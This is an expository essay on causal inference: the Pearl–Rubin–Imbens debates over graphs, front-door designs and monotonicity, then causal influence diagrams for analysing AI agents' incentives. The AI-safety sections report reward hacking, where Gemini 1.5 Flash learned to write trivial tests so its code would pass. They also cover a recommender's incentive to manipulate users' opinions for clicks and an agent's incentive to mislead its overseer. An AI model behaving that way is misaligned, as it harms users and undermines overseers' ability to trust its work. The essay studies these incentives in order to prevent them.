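Paul Rosenbaum, a statistician who had developed the idea of ignorability with Rubin, objected that an assumption must be justified before an inference can rest on it. A graph lets a researcher make many connected assumptions at once, and he thought this undesirable because each one needs support.

His main example was the Coronary Drug Project, a randomised trial that compared clofibrate, a drug for lowering blood lipids, with a placebo. Five-year mortality depended strongly on whether patients took their assigned pills:

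| | Good compliers | Poor compliers |
|---|---|---|
| Clofibrate | 15% | 25% |
| Placebo | 15% | 28% |

Total mortality was similar in the two groups, and patients who took their placebo faithfully did as well as those who took the drug faithfully, although the first row alone suggests that the drug saves lives. The patients who took their pills evidently differed from the others in ways that affected survival. Rosenbaum drew the graph assignment → amount of clofibrate consumed → survival, and argued that applying Pearl's front-door theorem would wrongly indicate a benefit.

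Pearl answered that the right graph was the imperfect-compliance graph described earlier, not Rosenbaum's chain. In that graph, hidden traits affect both compliance and survival, so the theorem does not apply. He added that the data contradict the chain, which implies that survival is independent of assignment given the amount of clofibrate consumed.

A rough calculation supports him, assuming that poor compliers took no pills and that two-thirds of each group complied well. Under the chain, the placebo group and the poor compliers in the clofibrate group should have died at the same rate, because neither consumed any clofibrate. But about 19% of the placebo group died, compared with 25% of the poor compliers in the clofibrate group.

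This reply defends the theorem, but the evidence against the chain came from the placebo group. Without that group, an analyst would have only the first row of the table. A graph with a single arrow from consumption to survival and a graph with a hidden common cause would both fit that row perfectly, so the analyst would need other grounds to suspect a hidden cause.

Rosenbaum's other example shows how easily people fail to do so. In 1976, Ewan Cameron and Linus Pauling compared cancer patients who took vitamin C with patients who did not, and concluded that the vitamin prolonged survival. A later randomised trial found no benefit. Pearl points out that the two studies have different graphs, since only the first allows a hidden common cause of treatment and survival. But Cameron and Pauling had written that they believed their groups were close to random samples. They would presumably have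 drawn the graph without the hidden cause, and the calculus would have led them to the same conclusion.

Rosenbaum lists several things that can warrant a causal conclusion, including random assignment, evidence that the conclusion would hold despite large errors in the assumptions (as it would for heavy smoking and lung cancer), and a theory that makes many separate predictions that all prove correct. The do-calculus supplies none of these by itself, although a graph with many missing arrows does make many testable predictions about independence.

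Pearl concedes that observational studies usually cannot test the assumptions in a graph. He defends relying on them on the grounds that science would stall if every study had to re-establish everything. Once a careful trial has shown that vitamin C does not affect cancer survival, later researchers can leave out the arrow from vitamin C to survival and use its absence to derive something new. This is a good argument for using graphs to store results, provided that a result supports each missing arrow.

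### Instruments and monotonicity

Arrows show which variables enter an equation but not what the equation looks like. In their 1995 comment, Imbens and Rubin complained that this leaves out useful knowledge, such as the fact that a treatment helps sick people and does nothing for healthy ones. Their most important case concerns instruments, which are variables that affect the treatment, affect the outcome only through the treatment, and share no hidden causes with the outcome. The standard example is random assignment in a trial with imperfect compliance.

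Let Z be assignment, and let X(1) and X(0) be the treatment a person would take if assigned to the drug or to the control group, respectively. Compliers take the drug only if assigned to it. Always-takers and never-takers ignore their assignment, and defiers do the opposite of what they are told. The monotonicity assumption is that X(1) ≥ X(0) for everyone, so there are no defiers.

Under this assumption, assignment changes the treatment of compliers only. Its effect on the average outcome is therefore the share of compliers multiplied by the average effect among them. Its effect on the proportion taking the drug is the share of compliers. Dividing the first by the second gives

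E[Y(1) − Y(0) | complier] = (E[Y | Z=1] − E[Y | Z=0]) / (E[X | Z=1] − E[X | Z=0])

Suppose 70% of the people assigned to a drug take it, as do 10% of the control group, and 62% of the assigned group recover, compared with 50% of the control group. Under monotonicity, 60% of people are compliers, and the drug raises their recovery rate by 12/0.6 = 20 percentage points. Without monotonicity, the same figures could come from a population with 70% compliers, whose recovery rate the drug raises by 10 points, and 10% defiers, whose recovery rate it lowers by 50 points.

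In the clofibrate trial, nobody in the placebo group could take the drug, which rules out defiers. Because total mortality was similar in the two groups, the numerator is close to zero, and the drug apparently did little for the patients who took it.

Imbens wrote that graphs still had no natural way to represent monotonicity 25 years after he and Rubin raised the problem. Pearl replied in *On Imbens’s Comparison of Two Approaches to Empirical Economics* (2020) that his framework includes potential outcomes, so an analyst can write the assumption in the same symbols. This is true of structural causal models, but it doesn't extend the do-calculus, because the do-calculus rules use only the graph, and the graph is the same with and without defiers. The rules also can't address the effect among compliers, because what makes someone a complier is how they would act under two different assignments.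 In *The Book of Why* (2018), Pearl and Dana Mackenzie acknowledge that instruments can provide causal information beyond the do-calculus.

Later work adds monotonicity to the equations. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) describes it as a plausible but untestable assumption that makes some retrospective questions answerable. In the hospital example, monotonicity means that the drug never prevents a recovery. If everyone were treated, 70% would recover, compared with 60% if nobody were, so under monotonicity 10/70, or one in seven, of the recovered patients owe their recovery to the drug. Without this assumption, the recovery rates for mild and severe cases are consistent with any share from one in seven to one in two.

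*Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records* (2026) proves a similar result for longer causal chains. If the exposure and everything downstream of it are binary, and changing one of these variables from 0 to 1 never directly lowers another, then the probability in question equals the lowest value that the weaker assumptions allow.

Some researchers have tried to draw such assumptions in the graph itself, but Imbens does not find the resulting diagrams illuminating.

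### Interventions that nobody can carry out

Potential-outcomes researchers generally want every cause to correspond to something a person could at least conceivably change, whereas Pearl applies do(x) to any variable. He and Imbens have argued most directly about obesity. People can lose weight through diet, exercise or surgery, which may affect mortality differently. Pearl accepts this but holds that do(obesity) is still well defined, as a virtual intervention in which nature sets a person's weight and leaves everything else intact.

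Imbens isn't sure what this means, or why a policymaker would want to know the answer. He also argues that it is hard to judge whether an analysis is sound without a specific intervention in mind. Diet could be a confounder of obesity and mortality, or a step on the path between them, depending on the intervention and its timing. He recalls a similar discussion with Rubin about the effect of child poverty. They decided the question was ill-posed, and the discussion led to a study of lottery winners.

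Pearl's definition is coherent if the graph specifies what stays fixed. If exercise affects mortality both through weight and in other ways, do(obesity) captures only the effect of weight. That effect may matter to a biologist, but it doesn't predict the results of an exercise programme. Pearl usually replies that the analyst should model the real policy with its side effects, which requires specifying the programme, much as Imbens wants.

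The two sides also have similar views on discrimination. Pearl writes that the relevant cause in an employment case is the employer's awareness of the applicant's sex, which someone could change. Imbens praises an experiment that varied whether the names on job applications sounded white or African American. They disagree more about natural events. Pearl sees no difficulty in writing an equation for the damage caused by earthquakes, and thinks debating whether earthquakes can be "assigned" wastes researchers' time.

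James Robins showed in his 1995 comment that the do-calculus does not depend on this dispute. Pearl's model implies potential outcomes for every variable in the graph, including age and sex. Robins proposed a weaker model that requires them only for the treatments of interest. If each treatment is as good as random given the measured and unmeasured history before it, his 1986 formula gives the effect. Researchers can then use Pearl's rules to work out whether the available data determine the formula's value, relying only on the independences encoded in the graph. A researcher who rejects the idea of intervening on sex can therefore still use the calculus to study a drug.

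The drawback of this is that missing arrows must then stand for independences between variables that may not be causal. Pearl thinks people judge causal claims more accurately than claims of independence. Robins did not fully agree, and warned that investigators often have only shaky beliefs to guide them when they leave out arrows.

### The shortage of convincing applications

The front-door formula is the calculus's best-known new result, and critics have concentrated on its main example, the effect of smoking through tar. David Cox and Nanny Wermuth wrote in 1995 that one could rarely be confident that a hidden factor affecting treatment and outcome had no direct effect on the variable between them. Imbens and Rubin noted that smokers may be more likely to live in cities, where pollution exposes them to more tar. Pearl apologised for a summary that had mentioned only one of the assumptions,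 and pointed out that the graph showed the others.

The statistician David Freedman had three objections to the smoking graph. The gene might affect tar deposits directly, smoking might cause cancer in other ways, and nobody can measure tar accurately in the lungs of living people. Imbens added that a hazardous workplace might cause both tar deposits and cancer. Any of the three causal possibilities would invalidate the formula. Pearl and Mackenzie responded that they would defer to cancer specialists. Imbens doubts that many better examples exist if the method's advocates won't defend the assumptions of their favourite one.

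Economists often cite a 2018 study of job training by Adam Glynn and Konstantin Kashin. The treatment is signing up for a programme, the intermediate variable is enrolling, and the outcome is later earnings. People who sign up may differ from others in motivation, which nobody measures. The front-door formula requires that, among people who have signed up, motivation does not affect who enrols, which is hard to believe. Glynn and Kashin wrote that the assumptions would not hold for job training programmes.

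Breum, Rytgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional*, describe several later applications. Bellemare and colleagues (2024) studied whether passengers who choose a shared Uber or Lyft ride tip differently from those who ride alone. The intermediate variable is whether the passenger ends up sharing the car. This design is more promising, because whether a match turns up depends largely on what other passengers request. It still requires that choosing to share affects tipping only through actual sharing, and that the analyst adjust for time and place if they influence both matching and tipping.

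Another study examined mobile stroke units, ambulances equipped to treat strokes on the spot. Nobody had recorded how crews decided whether to wait for the unit, so back-door adjustment was impossible. The researchers used the time from dispatch to clot-dissolving treatment as the intermediate variable. The formula gives the full effect on patients' condition three months later only if the units help solely by speeding up this treatment.

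A third study traced the effect of chronic pain on mortality through opioid prescriptions. Pain could also shorten life in other ways, but Breum and colleagues explain that, under a different set of assumptions, the front-door formula can still measure the part of the effect that passes through the intermediate variable. Researchers have also shown that the front-door assumptions can be tested under some additional conditions. *Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) addresses the case that worried Cox and Wermuth, in which the intermediate variable has a hidden confounder.

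Even so, *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) describes the front-door criterion as virtually absent from the social sciences. Pearl saw "much truth" in Imbens's complaint about missing examples, but blamed leading economists for warning their colleagues against graphs. He contrasts economics with epidemiology, where researchers use them routinely. The warnings may explain why economists rarely use graphs, but they don't show that economists would find many credible front-door designs if they did. Breum and colleagues call real applications limited, even counting the recent ones in epidemiology.

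A believable graph also does not guarantee a useful estimate. Pearl cautioned in 1995 that identification analysis assumes a sample so large that sampling error can be ignored, and that a formula is only a first step towards an estimate with a confidence interval. In the invented smoking data from earlier, a sample of 200 people would include only about ten non-smokers with tar and ten smokers without it. The front-door estimate gives the cancer rates in these two small groups as much weight as the rates in the other two groups, which have about 90 people each. The estimated effect of 16 percentage points would have a standard error of about nine points, so the study could not rule out that smoking has no effect, even if every arrow in the graph were correct.

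## Analysing an AI agent's incentives with causal influence diagrams

AI-safety researchers use causal graphs to work out what an AI system could gain by learning about its surroundings or influencing them. Their main tool is the causal influence diagram, in which some nodes represent an agent's decisions and others its utility. People who build an AI system know some of the arrows for certain, because they decide what the system observes and what earns it reward, whereas an economist often has to guess which arrows belong in a graph. Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to help people choose well. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses them to predict the behaviour of machine-learning systems trained to optimise an objective.

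### From causal graph to influence diagram

An influence diagram has three types of node. Chance nodes are ordinary variables, decision nodes are the agent's choices, and utility nodes are the numbers whose expected sum the agent maximises. An arrow into a chance or utility node still marks a direct cause. An arrow into a decision node is called an information link, and it means that the agent observes the variable at the arrow's tail before deciding.

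A decision node has no equation of its own. The agent supplies one by adopting a policy, a rule that gives a possibly random decision for each combination of observations. The diagram then becomes an ordinary structural causal model, and do(x) has its usual meaning.

In the hospital example, treatment would be the decision node, recovery would be the utility node, and the arrow from severity to treatment would be an information link. One policy is to treat 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. The optimal policy is to treat every patient, because the drug raises the recovery rate in both groups.

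### Four kinds of incentive

Everitt and colleagues define four concepts for diagrams with a single decision, and give a graphical test for each. Below, D is the decision, U is utility (earlier sections used U for a hidden variable) and W is any other variable.

A variable W that is not a consequence of the decision D has value of information if observing it before deciding would let the agent achieve a higher expected utility. Once the arrow W → D is added, if it is missing, the diagram admits value of information for W exactly when D and the agent's other observations fail to d-separate W from the utility nodes downstream of D.

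*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that recommends a daily calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The best intake depends on the user's physical activity. The system can't observe this, so it relies on a step count. Both physical activity and the step count have value of information. An estimate of walking distance calculated from the step count has none, because the step count d-separates it from fitness.

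A variable W has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that some intervention do(W=w) would change the decision D in some circumstances. The test for this first removes the information links from all observations that fail the value-of-information test. The diagram admits a response incentive on W exactly when a directed path from W to D remains.

Suppose a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the student's education and later grades. Gender has no effect on grades, so its link to the prediction is useless and can be removed from the diagram, but the path race → high school → prediction remains. Every optimal policy may therefore give some applicants a different prediction than if their race had been different. Hiding the high school from the system removes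 this incentive to respond to race. It also gives race value of information, which it lacked while the school was visible, so the system would use race if it gained access to it.

A variable W has value of control if the agent could get higher expected utility by choosing the equation for W as well as its own policy. The diagram allows this exactly when a directed path from W to a utility node remains after the useless links are deleted as before. In an example from *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Mr Jones wants green grass. He may value control of the weather, which affects the grass, and of the weather forecast, which he could make more accurate. Control of the newspaper has no value to him, because it could affect the grass only through an observation that he can ignore.

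A variable can have value of control even if the agent cannot influence it, as with the weather, so value of control overstates what shapes an agent's behaviour. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program, which would always benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation but may have no way to bring it about. The fourth concept adds the requirement that the agent can influence the variable.

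Instrumental control incentive: let W(d) be the value W would take under an alternative decision d, and let U(W(d)) be the utility if W took that value while the agent's actual decision stayed the same. There is an instrumental control incentive on W if, under every optimal policy and for some observations o,

E[U(W(d)) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

The diagram admits one exactly when it contains a directed path from D through W to a utility node.

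All four tests are sound and complete. A test is sound if failing it guarantees that no model with that diagram has the incentive, whatever its equations. It is complete if passing it guarantees that at least one model with that diagram has the incentive. Passing therefore shows only that the incentive is possible. Severity in the hospital example passes the value-of-information test, but with the numbers given earlier, knowing it does not help the decision-maker, who should treat everybody anyway. If the drug harmed mild cases, knowing severity would help, even though the diagram would be the same.

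The completeness proof for instrumental control incentives constructs a model from any path from D through W to U. In this model, D can be 0 or 1, and every later variable on the path copies the one before it. The optimal decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. Setting W to the value it would have had under D = 0 reduces the utility to 0, so this model has the incentive.

### Redesigning a recommender

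The main safety example of Everitt and colleagues is a system that recommends posts and receives utility for clicks. It observes only a model of the user's original opinions. The posts affect clicks directly, and they also affect them by changing the user's opinions:

posts → clicks

posts → influenced opinions → clicks

The designers want the system to find posts that suit the user. They don't want it to manipulate the user into clicking more.

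Suppose neutral posts get clicks at a rate of 0.50 and leave users' opinions unchanged. Polarising posts would get a rate of 0.40 from a user whose opinions had not changed, but they change opinions, which raises the rate to 0.70. A system rewarded for actual clicks does best by showing polarising posts. We can check for an instrumental control incentive by keeping the polarising posts but setting the user's opinions to what they would have been under neutral posts. The click rate falls from 0.70 to 0.40, so the incentive is present.

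Everitt and colleagues propose instead rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. Posts still influence opinions in the new diagram, but no arrow runs from influenced opinions to the utility, so the system can no longer gain reward by influencing opinions. It now compares 0.50 with 0.40 and shows neutral posts. It still has an instrumental control incentive on predicted clicks, so it still selects posts that the user would like.

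The redesign depends on how the prediction model is trained. If its training data came from users whom earlier polarising posts had influenced, it could predict a rate close to 0.70 and bring the problem back. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it on posts offered individually. In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) describes a version that rewards the clicks a user would have made after seeing only inert posts, which do not change opinions. Nobody can observe these clicks, because the user actually sees the recommended posts. Inferring them from data requires further assumptions about how opinions and behaviour change over time.

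Removing the incentive to change opinions also doesn't prevent the system from changing them. If polarising posts got 0.55 from users with unchanged opinions, the redesigned system would choose them for that reason, and opinions would shift as a side effect. Carey defines an impact incentive to cover such cases. The incentive is present if every optimal policy moves W more than a chosen distance from its value under some baseline policy. A diagram admits an impact incentive exactly when W and a utility node are both descendants of D, as influenced opinions and predicted clicks are here.

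Designers could instead penalise the system for moving opinions away from a baseline. This would give it an instrumental control incentive to keep opinions where they are, even when users would otherwise change their minds for good reasons.

### Which of Pearl's tools the analysis uses

The definitions rely on the do-operator, on interventions that replace an equation with a new rule instead of a constant, and on counterfactuals such as U(W(d)). The value-of-information test uses d-separation, which also determines the links to delete in the tests for response incentives and value of control.

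An analyst can apply all four tests without the three rules of the do-calculus, because the tests determine only whether a graph allows an incentive. Everitt and colleagues don't use the rules in their soundness arguments either, relying instead on d-separation, directed paths and counterfactuals. Carey, however, uses a version of rule 3 in the proof about impact incentives to show that changing the policy can't affect variables that are not descendants of the decision. This version comes from the sigma-calculus, which extends the do-calculus to interventions that install a new rule for setting a variable.

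Because the tests use only the graph, they can't measure how strong an incentive is. If polarising posts reached a click rate of only 0.45 after changing opinions, the original recommender would choose neutral posts at 0.50, but it would have the same diagram and pass the same tests. Estimating the strength of an instrumental control incentive would raise the problem of identifiability again. As Carey points out, the definition compares outcomes across hypothetical worlds that no experiment can observe together, so even unlimited experiments might not be enough without further assumptions.

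### Who draws the diagram

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires knowing the causal relationships, but note that these often follow from how designers build the agent and its objective. This is a good answer for the arrows into the decision and the reward, but the arrow from posts to opinions is a claim about people and needs evidence.

Some recent work automates part of drawing these diagrams. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives a procedure for adding utility nodes to a causal graph, one for each variable that contributes value of its own. Arrows run to each utility node from that variable and its direct effects. Someone still has to supply the graph and the utility function. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) has a language-model agent draw a diagram of its task before acting and revise it while working. People can inspect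 the diagram, but its arrows may be wrong if the model misunderstands the task.

A more basic choice is which part of a system to treat as the agent. This choice can change the incentives the analysis finds, even when the system's behaviour is identical. Carey considers a program that uses Q-learning, a method that estimates the total reward following each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the whole program is an agent maximising reward over two steps, it has an instrumental control incentive on the state between them. If the agent is only the component that picks the highest estimate, its effect on that state is a side effect and the incentive disappears.

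Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, try to settle such questions by experiment. Roughly, they count a system as an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In their example, a mouse on ice can choose to go left or right. It slips the opposite way with probability 0.25, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, compared with 0.30 if it chooses left. If the experimenter makes the cheese more likely to be on the left and the mouse learns of this, it chooses left instead.

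Further experiments show what the mouse is after. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it stops adapting to changes in how slippery the ice is. Position therefore matters to it only as a means. An algorithm based on such tests labels the decisions and utilities, and Kenton and colleagues prove that it recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions:

- Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to a single agent and contains at least one of each.
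- Agents choose optimally after every change that the experimenter makes.
- Agents break ties between equally good policies in a fixed order.
- Only decisions adapt for the sake of their consequences.
- The experimenter can make any variable follow any deterministic function of its direct causes.

The last assumption is realistic mainly in simulations. The second means that the method assumes optimal behaviour and can't test for it.

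### Incentives and trained models

Under this definition, a thermostat is not an agent. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would behave as before, although designers who knew about the change would have built it differently. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The training process is an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the trained policy is generally not one once its parameters are frozen. An incentive in the diagram therefore describes what training favours, which may differ from what the trained model has learned. Carey and colleagues say that incentive analysis predicts behaviour imperfectly, and only on the assumption that the system is "smart enough" to do what helps it attain its goals.

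Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested in *MONA* how far changing a model's incentives changes what it learns. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the total reward over a task, so the diagram contains paths from each action through later states to later rewards. MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, which is an estimate, made without seeing the outcome, of how useful the action will be. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this removes the instrumental control incentive on all later states and rewards but leaves one on the immediate state, reward and approval.

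In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. It received reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem well. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made them trivial to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its code did much better on those tests. Each method had ten training runs.

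The diagram also indicates when MONA should fail. If the overseer's approval depends on the actual outcome, there is again a path from the action through its later consequences to the reward. Farquhar and colleagues found that models could learn multi-step ways of exploiting the reward in this case.

This is good evidence that the analysis can guide training, although the experimenters designed the tasks so that a model could find the exploit. Farquhar and colleagues also caution that MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning provides. A model that got its goals some other way might still carry out such a plan. The agent also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer, since doing so can earn approval.

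### Whether capable agents learn the graph themselves

If a capable agent must have learned how its environment works, researchers might be able to recover the causal graph from the agent. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a result of this kind for an agent that is told how its environment has changed and must act well without retraining. The changes include fixing or shifting any variable, hiding some of the agent's inputs, and applying such changes at random with known probabilities. If the agent acts optimally after all of them, its decisions determine the causal graph and joint distribution of all the variables that affect its utility. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, its decisions determine an approximate model, which may miss weak arrows. For small shortfalls, the model's error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

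The proof finds the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a system scores 1 for each correct diagnosis and knows that 80% of patients have a disease, but has no information about individual patients. Someone tells it that a random share of patients has been cured, leaving a fraction p untreated. The share still ill is 0.8p, so the system should stop diagnosing the disease when this falls below half, which happens when p is below 0.625. An observer who sees only this switch can recover the original disease rate by calculating 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

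The observer then tells the system that nobody has been exposed to a certain chemical, and the switch moves to p = 0.8. The disease rate without exposure must be 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so the observer can infer from the system's diagnoses alone that exposure affects the disease.

The theorem holds for almost all diagrams in which some change in the environment would alter the best policy and the decision does not affect utility through any other variable. The second condition rules out an instrumental control incentive on anything except the utility itself. The theorem therefore covers diagnosis and classification but not the recommender, where manipulation is the concern. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend further, and according to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended it in 2025 to sequences of decisions that affect the environment.

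*General agents contain world models* (2025) varies the agent's goals instead of its environment. An agent that does well on a sufficiently rich range of multi-step goals must have learned approximately how each action changes the state of the world. This knowledge is less than a causal graph, because it doesn't determine which variables within a state affect which others. An agent that optimises only its immediate results need not have learned how its actions change the state.

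Carey doubts that designers will soon get diagrams from these theorems. Real systems adapt to some changes and not to others, so they may have only part of a causal model, and whatever they have learned is spread across thousands or millions of weights. A system's behaviour in its training environment is also much weaker evidence than its behaviour under every possible change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that behaviour in training doesn't uniquely determine an AI system's beliefs or what it will do in a new environment. It does narrow the possibilities to a range, provided that some causal model can represent the system's behaviour.
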